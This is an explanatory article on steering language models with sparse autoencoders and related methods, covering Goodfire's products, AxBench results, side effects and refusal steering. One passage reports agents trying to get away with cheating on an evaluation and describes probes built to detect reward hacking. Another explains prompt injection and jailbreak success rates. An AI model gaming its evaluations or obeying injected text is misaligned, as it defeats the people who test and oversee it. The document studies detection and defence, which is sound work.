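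Steering is harder to combine with caching, which lets a server store the intermediate results for a long prompt and reuse them for other requests that begin the same way. Anthropic (2024) introduced this option in August of that year and told developers it could cut their costs by up to 90%. Steering every token changes the stored results in all the layers after the edit, so the server can reuse them only for requests with the same edits. If every user has a personal slider, the provider loses much of this saving unless it steers only the tokens after the shared prompt.

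It may not always be necessary to train an autoencoder for every model. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can study a network's own neurons directly. He disputes the superposition hypothesis, on which much of the work with autoencoders is based, and believes that researchers misread the early evidence for it. He also believes that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and estimated that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons.

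If he is right, a company could offer controls for a new model without first training an autoencoder on it. But Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, worries that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it. That matters for a commercial control because a developer who amplifies a neuron changes everything it does, including effects nobody has noticed.

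### After Ember

SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) still described Ember as the company's flagship platform in April 2025. In February 2026 Goodfire added a one-line update to Ho's article, saying that it had deprecated its autoencoder demo and the API but giving no reason. API Evangelist's *Goodfire*, an October 2026 profile in an independent directory of APIs, still lists the Ember API but describes the company as consolidating its interpretability work into a newer platform called Silico.

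By then, Goodfire's research had moved from sparse autoencoders towards the geometric structure that concepts form inside a model, as two of its founders explained in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. That shift would make a product built entirely on autoencoder features less attractive to maintain, but weak demand or the cost of supporting new models could equally explain the decision.

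Developers who want to steer a model today mostly have to run it themselves. Goodfire's published autoencoders still work with the two Llama models, and open-source projects such as EasySteer and IBM's steering toolkit can change a model's activations. Another tool, miLLM, shows which features are active while a model runs. According to miLLM's *Probe Monitoring*, the tool runs the residual stream at the autoencoder's layer through the encoder and displays between 5 and 100 of the strongest features, without affecting the answer. These tools give developers more freedom than Ember did, but developers have to do the work that Goodfire used to do for them.

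Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* presents Silico as a platform for understanding, debugging and designing one's own models, whereas Ember's typical user was building an application on a model that somebody else had trained. Silico's central component is an AI agent that Goodfire calls a "model neuroscientist". Given a research goal, the agent plans experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results that the user can inspect. Its tools include sparse autoencoders and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its internal causes or its training data, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*.

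The price also seems aimed at research teams rather than individual app developers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reported that enterprise customers pay $1,000 a month per seat, though this is cheap next to Goodfire's staffed research projects, which can easily cost seven figures. Verdantix, a research firm, describes one version that individual researchers can download for macOS and another that companies can install on their own infrastructure. The second version avoids one of Ember's limits, because customers can study private models without giving Goodfire the weights.

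Goodfire also sells monitoring, which uses a model's activations without changing them. Its *Customer Stories* lists monitors that run alongside a model among the main uses for customers, and in October 2026 the company brought a monitoring product to Baseten, which hosts AI models. Such monitors rely on probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations to estimate whether something is present, such as personal data or an attempt to cheat. The simplest kind computes a dot product, as an autoencoder's encoder does for one feature. Engineers train a probe on labelled examples of the one thing they want to detect, so they do not need a full catalogue of features.

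Probes take little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. In a project on detecting personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten, Goodfire found that probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common set-ups that use a language model to judge the text, with comparable accuracy. Goodfire also put a probe on the activations of a separate model that ran alongside the main one. The probe scored 96%, while the separate model scored only 51% when Goodfire asked it for a verdict in words. Probes that used autoencoder features did better than the alternatives when Goodfire trained them on artificial examples and tested them on real data. Autoencoders were therefore useful to a paying customer, but for detection rather than steering.

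Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applied the same method to AI agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score in training or on a test without doing the task as intended. Goodfire's researchers found a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and built probes to detect it in real time. Their main example was the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which hundreds of OpenAI agents tried to find out how to get away with cheating on an evaluation.

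Monitoring is easier to sell than steering in one respect. A customer can test a probe on labelled examples, count its misses and false alarms, and decide what to do about each alert. The model's answers stay the same until somebody acts on an alert. A steering edit changes the answers directly, so the customer also has to check how it affects everything else the model does.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to train probes that recognise prompts seeking help with cyberattacks. They got the best accuracy with little compute by pairing the probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. Google has since put probes for detecting misuse into public versions of Gemini. It runs them itself, so customers get the protection without access to the activations.

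## Steering measured against prompting and fine-tuning

In January 2025, about a month after Ember's launch, a group based mainly at Stanford University published a comparison missing from Goodfire's case. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering against prompting and fine-tuning on hundreds of concepts. Prompting steered models better than any other method tested, and SAE features did far worse. Some newer steering methods have since beaten prompting on the same benchmark, but they don't use labelled features.

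### How AxBench works

The steering half of AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept into its answers to unrelated requests while still answering them. AxBench used two of Google's open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, it drew 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs Google had published for these models.

The researchers gave the methods 144 training examples per concept. Half were answers that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written to include the concept, and half were ordinary answers from the model being steered. The researchers then tested each method on ten requests per concept from AlpacaEval, a public collection of instructions. For the steering methods, they tried 14 strengths, used five of the requests to choose the best one for each concept, and reported its score on the other five.

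An AI judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: how well it included the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used the same scoring and printed some of the answers. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma-2-9B correctly translated "good evening" into French and reminded the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and listed sights in Beijing. It got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, and any zero makes the overall score 0. An ordinary average would have been 1. Golden Gate Claude's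 pretzel recipe would probably have scored badly too.

### The results

To test prompting, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a prompt for each concept and placed it before the request. They also tested full fine-tuning, LoRA and LoReFT. LoReFT leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to its activations. Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning, although it could equally count as activation steering.

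AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, a method that learns a single direction w for a concept from examples. During training, it measures how far the activation h at each token lies along that direction, as ReLU(h · w). It averages the highest of these values and adds that multiple of w to the activations. Training adjusts w to make the example answers more probable, and penalises nonzero values at the remaining tokens. Training therefore fits the same direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.

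The table gives the average scores. The columns for the two models each average over two layers.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested | 0.676 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
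| SAE feature | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

In a concept-by-concept comparison that counted ties as half a win, prompting had a 94.5% win rate against the SAE feature, and even difference in means had a 58.7% win rate against it.

Prompting and LoReFT scored about the same on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting's score rose by half while the scores of the simple steering methods barely changed. Wu and colleagues did not test why. It is probably because a prompt relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, which improves with size, while a fixed vector does not. Jørgensen and Hansen remark that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow prompts. That objection is reasonable when judging SAEs as a scientific tool, but a customer only wants to know which method works. Commercial models are much larger than Gemma-2-9B and follow instructions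 better, so prompting's lead over simple vectors could well be wider on them.

SAEs had some disadvantages in this test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract concepts, which explains at least part of the poor result. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the version that had not yet learned to follow instructions. But the test also favored SAEs, because every concept came from the label of an existing feature, while a concept that a developer chooses may have no matching feature.

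The researchers also tried to correct bad labels by choosing, for each concept, the feature that best distinguished training examples with the concept from those without it. This made the features much better at detection. The chance that a text with the concept got a higher rating than one without it rose from about 70% to 92%. Difference in means, which was among the best detectors, reached 94%. But the features' steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. A feature can reliably detect a concept without being a good way to produce it, which fits with Goodfire's later success in selling monitors.

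AxBench also tests whether a method can insert an unrelated concept into every answer, which few businesses want a chatbot to do. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that concepts taken from SAE features are often very fine-grained, and that the benchmark's requests are sampled at random instead of designed to test each concept. Tests of more practical changes, such as a formal tone or shorter answers, might give different results.

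### A partial defence of SAEs

Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, published their reply in May 2026, arguing that the features in AxBench had the wrong labels. They labeled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. The people who wrote the posts had already tagged them by topic.

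Their method works as follows:

1. For each feature, it calculates the share of tokens in each post at which the feature is active.
2. It treats a share above some threshold as a prediction that the post has a given tag, such as "baseball", and compares these predictions with the real tags. A feature scores well if it is active in most posts with the tag and in few others.
3. It discards tags with too few posts behind them, and features that seem to have little effect on the model's output.
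4. It keeps the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

They then clamped each of these features in Gemma-2-9B, as Anthropic had done with its Golden Gate Bridge feature, and chose the best of 20 strengths for each. In AxBench, SAE features had scored 0.19 and 0.14 at two layers of this model, while LoRA had scored 0.60 and 0.58. On several forums, the average score was now about level with LoRA's, but prompting still did better.

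This is a large improvement, but it doesn't show that SAEs now match LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench, which used more obscure concepts. When they ran prompting on their own simpler labels, its score rose as well, so LoRA's might have risen too. Their method also chooses the concepts along with the features, finding 50 topics that the SAE represents well, whereas a customer usually already has a topic in mind. Using a public set of SAEs, they also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well, which was one of the two models that Goodfire had offered.

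They seem to be mistaken that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, which they give as one explanation for the gain. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept. The better labels and easier topics are therefore more likely to account for the gain.

Jørgensen and Hansen also examined the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It gave one answer 0 for the concept when a "cavalry" feature made the model write about a hungry horse. In a small trial, Danish students gave some aspects of the answers higher ratings than GPT-4o-mini did, but the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method over another.

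Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend feature steering for products. They call it "an exercise in controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

### AxBench since 2025

Researchers have used AxBench as a target, and their scores have risen quickly. The table shows results on the 500 concepts from layer 20 of each model.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
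| --- | --- | --- |
| SAE feature (2025) | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| ReFT-r1 (2025) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting (2025) | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS (2026) | 1.025 | 1.185 |

A-PSR comes from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, who work at Nokia Bell Labs. They ran a model with and without a steering prompt and compared the activations token by token. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same amount everywhere. They therefore let the strength depend on the current activation x:

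x′ = x + α · ReLU(w · x + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the strength the engineer chooses, and the middle term sets how much steering each token receives. That term has the same form as an SAE encoder for a single feature. In the best version, which outperformed prompting, training adjusts w, b and z at every layer until the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces.

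Their results also suggest that the usual ways of finding a direction limit steering more than adding the direction does. A single constant vector that they trained at one layer of Gemma-2-9B to imitate a prompt scored 0.903, while the difference-in-means vector, which acts on the model in the same way, scored 0.322.

*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FLAS, which replaces the steering vector with a small network. The network takes a written description of a concept and moves the activation in three small steps, each depending on the result of the one before. After training on about 16,000 concepts, it can steer towards concepts it has never seen. On unseen concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model, against 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model it scored 1.113 against 1.091, too close to count as a clear win. HyperSteer also uses a description, from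 which it generates a steering vector, but it scored below prompting on unseen concepts.

Small differences between studies mean little on AxBench because each team samples its own requests. Wu and colleagues did not release theirs, as *From Input to Output* (2026) notes. Prompting's score has still held up, with *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) reporting 1.079 from a new run on Gemma-2-9B. LoRA's score seems less reliable. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.641 in AxBench but 0.914 in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026). The two tests used different requests and answer lengths, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AxBench underrated fine-tuning.

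A higher AxBench score doesn't necessarily make a method the better choice, because the benchmark measures only three things. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities. Several steering methods produced the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but all of them also caused more side effects overall.

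The trade-off already appears in the judge's scores for ordinary English requests. The table shows how scores changed from those of the unsteered 2B model, on scales of 0 to 2. The last column gives the share of the overall improvement that remained when requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Kept in other languages |
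| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

SAE features are missing because Yang and colleagues left out methods that improved the overall score by less than 0.1.

A-PSR is an alternative for someone who wants the concept to be unmistakable and can accept some less relevant answers. Prompting is more attractive for most products because it has a strong effect and does little damage. But all of these comparisons use small models from 2024, and the newest methods have had little independent testing on larger ones.

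### A test of Goodfire's automatic steering

AxBench did not include Goodfire's product, Ember. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, the write-up of a one-week project, describes a test of Ember's Auto Steer function. The January 2025 experiments used both of Ember's Llama models, the 8B and the 70B.

The test had 10 goals, such as "be professional" or "be creative", and 30 prompts for each. Twenty of the prompts were the same for every goal and ranged from stories about cats to quantum computing. The other ten were specific to the goal, and five of those made the goal harder to achieve. Each method therefore produced 300 answers per model.

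The author compared four ways of pursuing a goal with a control that had no steering:

- Simple prompting added the goal to the end of the prompt.
- Auto Steer changed the features and left the prompt alone.
- In the "agentic" method, Llama 3.3 70B looked at the ten features whose labels best matched the goal and picked three, along with their strengths.
- The combined method used simple prompting and Auto Steer together.

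GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for behaviour, where a 3 for behaviour meant no change. Simple prompting matched or beat both feature-based methods on most goals and left coherence unchanged. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed behaviour less than prompting did. In one of the worst cases, a model steered to be more creative was asked for a story about a magical forest. Its answer began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark" and continued that way, apparently because the feature made the model write about creativity rather than write creatively.

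Combining the two methods improved behaviour the most, by 0.4 points, especially for goals like being humorous or imaginative, but it reduced coherence as much as Auto Steer alone. On the 70B model, the agentic method beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so part of the problem was how Auto Steer chose features and strengths.

The author describes the numbers as directional. A single AI judge scored the answers, the choice of goals was arbitrary, and Goodfire updated its software afterwards. Still, the test was fairly close to how a customer would have used Ember, and the winning method was to add a few words to the prompt. Since Goodfire has withdrawn the API, nobody can repeat the test on a later version.

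### Where steering has done better

Prompting's advantage shrinks or disappears in some narrower tasks. Wu and colleagues cite a 2024 example in which Karvonen and colleagues used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, in its code. Karvonen and colleagues reported Pareto-optimal results, meaning that no competing method did better on one measure without doing worse on another. The task suits feature steering because it is easy to define and the goal is to suppress a behavior rather than add one. AxBench tested only whether methods could add a concept. Jørgensen and Hansen note that other researchers have since tried to remove concepts or knowledge with SAEs. However, success at removing one coding habit doesn't show that the approach would work for a brand voice.

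The evidence for steering is strongest when it is added to a prompt, as Stolfo and colleagues did in 2024. Heyman and Vandeputte reran that method and compared it with S-PSR, their own single-layer version. They used IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check, such as a required format. The table gives the percentage of instructions each model followed.

| Model | 2024 vector alone | Prompt alone | Prompt and 2024 vector | Prompt and S-PSR (2026) |
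| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini | 29.0 | 72.5 | 81.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.1 | 66.8 | 79.0 | 83.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.8 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 | 85.7 | 88.7 | 93.1 |

The vector from 2024 works poorly in place of the instruction, but adding it to the instruction helps on three of the four models. S-PSR raised the result by 7 to 24 percentage points over the prompt alone, but made the answers slightly less coherent, by up to 6 points on a 100-point scale. A developer whose software breaks when an answer arrives in the wrong format might accept that. The gain is smallest on Gemma-2-9B, which already followed most of the instructions, so there is probably less room for improvement on a current commercial model.

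Heyman and Vandeputte also tested personality traits. They steered three models with 3 to 8 billion weights towards being evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up, traits taken from earlier research. This comparison is fairer than most because they first adjusted A-PSR until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting, and then compared how strongly the answers showed each trait. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, A-PSR scored 83.9 out of 100 and prompting scored 71.6. On the two Llama models, A-PSR led by only about a point. Difference in means scored between 29 and 35 on all three models.

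There is also reasonable evidence for graded control, the advantage that Goodfire stressed most. The brevity vector from Stolfo and colleagues worked in stages, though unevenly, and FLAS works better at high strengths. When Jin and colleagues raised the strength of FLAS from 0.5 to 4, the concept became steadily more prominent while relevance and fluency stayed high. ReFT-r1 and difference in means broke down at high strengths in the same test. There is still no direct test of whether a steering dial or a well-written set of graded prompts is better at hitting specified levels.

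Another hope is that steering will be harder to override. In a prompt injection attack, a user's message or a web page that the model reads includes text telling the model to ignore its instructions. A steering vector isn't part of the text, so an attacker can't tell the model to disregard it in quite the same way, and Heyman and Vandeputte name resistance to such attacks as one of the attractions of steering. But hostile text also changes the activations and could push them in the opposite direction. Attacks aside, Yang and colleagues found that most steering methods lost part of their benefit when the language of the request changed, while prompting lost none.

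### What each method costs and when to use it

The table compares what the main methods require for one new behaviour.

| Method | Access | Data | Extra computation per answer | Adjustable strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Any chat window or API | None | Processing the prompt | Only through wording |
| LoRA | Weights, or a provider that trains | Dozens of example answers or more | Little, or none after merging | Usually fixed by training |
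| Difference in means | Activations | Two sets of example texts | One addition per token | Yes |
| SAE feature | Activations, and an SAE for that model | None | One addition per token, or slightly more for clamping | Yes |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1, A-PSR) | Weights | Dozens of example answers or more | Very little | Yes |
| FLAS | Weights | A description, after training on thousands of concepts | Roughly a tenth more | Yes |

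Examples are cheap if a language model writes them. Wu and colleagues paid less than $0.00006 for each, so a full set of 144 costs less than a cent. Checking whether the examples show the right behaviour will cost a company far more. Difference in means can work with the fewest examples. Yang and colleagues found that it kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a handful, though its full effect was small. LoRA, ReFT-r1 and A-PSR needed more data to approach their best results.

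If somebody has already published an SAE for the model, relabelling its features takes comparatively little compute. Jørgensen and Hansen could process most of their forums within 24 hours on a single server with Nvidia H100 chips.

A prompt takes almost no work to set up, but the model has to process it with every request. The AxBench-style prompts in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* averaged 93 tokens. Llama 3.3 70B would need about 6.5 trillion multiplications to process a prompt of that length, while adding a steering vector takes almost no computation. In practice the saving is modest, because caching greatly reduces the computation for a repeated prompt and a long answer takes far more computation than a short prompt. The saving could matter to a company that would otherwise attach several thousand tokens of instructions to every short request.

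For most developers, access to the model determines which method to use. Those who use a closed model through an ordinary API have to write prompts, and current evidence suggests they lose little by it. It also makes sense for developers who run open-weight models to start with a prompt, because it gives them a baseline that any other method has to beat.

If the prompt works but the model sometimes breaks a format rule, adding a trained steering vector is the best-supported next step. LoRA makes more sense when the behaviour is stable, there are good examples of it, and the instructions have become long or hard to put into words. LoRA is also more familiar and has much better software. Steering alone is worth the effort mainly when users need to adjust the strength of a behaviour, and the developer then has to measure what each setting does.

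SAE features suit developers who have no examples of the behaviour they want, or who want to see which controls a model has before deciding what to change. Trying a feature takes minutes if a labelled SAE for the model already exists. Developers should compare the result with what a one-sentence prompt achieves before building a product on it.

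## Side effects of steering

Steering a model towards one behaviour often changes others, which researchers call off-target effects. Yang and colleagues found that steering caused more of these effects than prompting did in two small Gemma models. Anthropic had already looked for them in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in October 2024.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, taken from the largest of three autoencoders. The researchers steered with one feature at a time by adding its direction to the model's activations, using nine steering factors between −20 and 20. At each setting, the model took two knowledge tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) and PubMedQA (biomedical research). It also took BBQ, a benchmark for nine kinds of social bias, and answered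 multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. The researchers ran every test on every feature, so they could also find effects they did not expect.

Accuracy on the knowledge tests held up fairly well at factors between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The same range applied to all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. If the factors are multiples of a feature's maximum activation, as in the earlier paper by Templeton and colleagues, the bridge feature, clamped at ten times its maximum, was well outside this range.

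Within the range, some features did what their labels suggested. Raising the factor for an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and a left-wing feature reduced them by 47%. Other results were harder to predict:

- A feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender-bias score by 10%, although awareness of bias sounds like something that would lower it. It also raised the age-bias score by 13%.
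- The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it does not appear to be active in texts about immigration. A feature that was specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%.

Two features came closer to what a company would want. Turning up "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower the bias scores on all nine of BBQ's dimensions. At a steering factor of 5, the second feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering, and the model still answered BBQ's questions about as accurately. The first feature may have slightly reduced accuracy. But the second feature lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%, and the researchers found these two among 29 candidates, so some of the apparent benefit could be luck.

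The measurements were also noisy. The researchers sampled ten answers per question and wrote that sampling more would have needed too much computing power. They used only multiple-choice tests, which show little about how a steered model behaves in a long conversation. They also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, which may have added side effects.

Anthropic also ran a small comparison with prompting on the abortion and immigration questions, which its researchers called preliminary. Prompts had off-target effects comparable to those of features, which suggests that steering is not the only cause. In the text that models learn from, people who oppose abortion may also be more likely to oppose immigration, so a model that moves towards one view by any method could move towards the other. That would not explain why the immigration feature had so little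 effect.

### Labels and effects

Steering can have off-target effects partly because a feature's label describes the texts that activate the feature, not the effect of adding its direction to the model's activations. The encoder determines when a feature is active, but steering uses the decoder's direction, which is trained to help reconstruct the activations. The effect on the output depends on how the model's later layers respond to that direction.

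A feature's label may not indicate in which direction the feature will shift the model's behavior. A feature that is active in discussions of gender bias could make the model more careful about gender, or it could make gender more prominent in its answers. Anthropic suggests that this added prominence may explain the higher gender-bias score.

In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) tested how accurate feature labels remain at different steering strengths. They argue that the usual check of a label, steering with one feature at one typical strength, is too narrow. They varied the strength, steered with several features together, and compared the results with those from steering in random directions.

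The clearest example is a feature of Gemma-2-2B. Its label, based on the texts in which it was most active, was roughly "AI disclaimer and comparison with humans". When asked open-ended questions about its interests, the unsteered model gave a disclaimer, such as a statement that it has no feelings, in 97.2% of its answers. With the feature turned down, this fell to 61.1%, as the label would suggest. But the model also began to write as "we", which nobody could have predicted from the label. It did so in 5.6% of unsteered answers and in all 36 steered ones. The steered text was as varied and fluent as before, so the change was not a sign that the model was breaking down.

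Turning up a similar feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B reduced disclaimers, the opposite of the intended effect. At a moderate strength, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4%, and the model started to write like a contemplative philosopher. Most of those answers soon became repetitive.

It is unclear how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no other such failure in which the text stayed coherent. They don't conclude from this that such failures are rare, because Qwen's text had usually deteriorated by the time steering was strong enough to change its style.

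### Interactions and large changes

Turning down several features together can also cause damage that turning down each one alone does not. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. At a moderate strength, when they turned down any one of the three, the model could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they turned down all three, it kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with misspellings and invented codes. A strict detector found such codes in 7 of 72 answers. They then tried five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the change, and found no such codes in 360 answers, although those sets damaged the text in other ways.

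Turning down several features together can do more damage than turning down one, possibly because the model can make up for the loss of a single feature by relying on related ones. If so, a developer who tests each control separately would miss the problem. The evidence is mixed. Turning down three features also changes the activations more, and in one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, turning down a single feature did about as much damage once the researchers had matched the size of the change.

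Steering can also cause side effects simply by changing activations too much. During training, a model's later layers receive only activations that the earlier layers produce. Steering can create combinations that never occur naturally, which Anthropic compares to ungrammatical sentences. At the strongest setting on Qwen, steering with one feature made the residual stream's vector 57% longer on average and turned it by about 50 degrees. The later layers still process such a vector, but they were not trained to produce useful output from it.

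The size of the change does not explain everything, because some directions do more harm than others. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama with features from the autoencoder that Goodfire had published for it, and with random directions that changed the activations by about as much. They then gave the model practical tasks that had nothing to do with the features:

| Change to the activations | Broken answers |
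| --- | --- |
| Three features turned down | 20.8% |
| One feature turned down | 12.5% |
| Random directions | 0% |

The first two rows are based on only 24 answers each, but the researchers found the same pattern in Qwen and Gemma. Presumably, the model uses the features' directions for many kinds of text, whereas a random direction mostly affects things the later layers don't use. The directions useful as controls may therefore also be the most likely to cause side effects.

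### Steering a model to refuse

Companies could use a control that makes a model refuse harmful requests more reliably. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to build one for Phi-3 Mini in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, but found that it made the model much worse at unrelated tasks.

Researchers from Microsoft and the research group EleutherAI trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features. They gave the model one plainly harmful request, which it refused, and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then clamped these features one at a time and counted how many test prompts the model refused. This method avoids the problem with labels because it selects features by their effect on refusals. Clamping the best feature raised refusals of harmful prompts from 58% to 96%.

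The table compares steering with a system prompt that told the model to be responsible and to resist attempts to bypass its safety instructions. GSM8K tests school mathematics. Steering strengths are on the autoencoder's own scale.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
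| Feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Some extra refusals of harmless prompts were to be expected, but the loss of knowledge and mathematical ability was more surprising, especially as random guessing on MMLU would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the steered model was refusing to answer the test questions and found no refusals. The model gave wrong answers in every subject and chose option C far more often than the other options.

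Researchers also tested whether safety features were unusually closely tied to the model's abilities by amplifying a philosophy feature instead. In some tests, accuracy fell at least as much as it had with the safety features. The steered model also claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this way of steering in general rather than from refusing requests.

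These results come from one small model and a small autoencoder, and a larger autoencoder might have had a more specific refusal feature. Milder settings also did less harm. With two refusal features clamped at 5, the success rate of one kind of automated attack fell from 54% to 8%, while the GSM8K score did not fall and the MMLU score fell by less than 5 points. Still, anyone considering a permanent "refuse more" setting in late 2024 had good reason to hesitate.

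### Steering only when needed

With conditional steering, the software checks the prompt and changes the activations only if the prompt meets some condition. This can avoid strengthening a model's tendency to refuse when it doesn't need to be stronger, such as while the model is solving a mathematics problem. Ember's conditions, which Goodfire used against jailbreaks, worked on the same principle.

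O'Brien and colleagues used a separate language model to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and steered Phi-3 Mini only on the unsafe ones. With the feature set to 12, Phi-3 Mini refused 85.9% of the harmful prompts and 9.1% of the harmless ones. Its MMLU score recovered from 36.0% to 66.2%, and its GSM8K score to 84.7%. Most of the remaining failures on harmful prompts occurred because the classifier had labeled those prompts safe. The makers of the test prompts also made the classifier, so it may be less accurate on a company's real traffic.

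The check can also use the model's own activations. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced CAST, which derives one vector for the condition and another for the behaviour, each from contrasting examples. While the model runs, the software calculates the cosine similarity between the current activation and the condition vector, which measures how closely their directions match, and steers when the result is on the chosen side of a threshold. Developers can define separate conditions for adult content, stereotypes or false advertising.

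Such a check can make a model refuse harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reported that models with CAST scored 0% on two mathematics benchmarks. On Llama 3.1 8B, the similarity values for most mathematics problems fell on the side of the threshold that triggered a refusal, so the model refused them. The researchers had an interest in a poor result for CAST, and a different threshold might have avoided it. But a developer who had tested the condition only on harmful requests and ordinary conversation would not have noticed the problem.

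The best recent results combine a condition with a better choice of features. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, worked with harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, such as a film producer's question about crowdfunding that is really about money laundering. Their method has three parts:

1. The unsteered model begins an answer. The software calculates which features contributed most to that beginning and sets them to zero for the actual answer.
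2. For the first part of the answer, the software also strengthens a fixed set of features that are more active in refusals than in ordinary answers or harmful ones.
3. An optional gate compares the average feature strengths in the prompt with a pattern typical of harmful prompts, and switches the steering on only if they are similar enough.

They tested it on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 2026 and compared it with an adapted version of O'Brien and colleagues' method. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. The last column shows unintended changes in the model's output.

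| Method | Harmful answers | Clear refusals | MMLU-Pro | Unintended changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.3% | 3.7% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Method from 2024 | 65.0% | 2.3% | 48.0% | 6.2% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 63.7% | 45.4% | 26.4% |
| REINS with gate | 26.7% | 62.7% | 49.9% | 0.1% |

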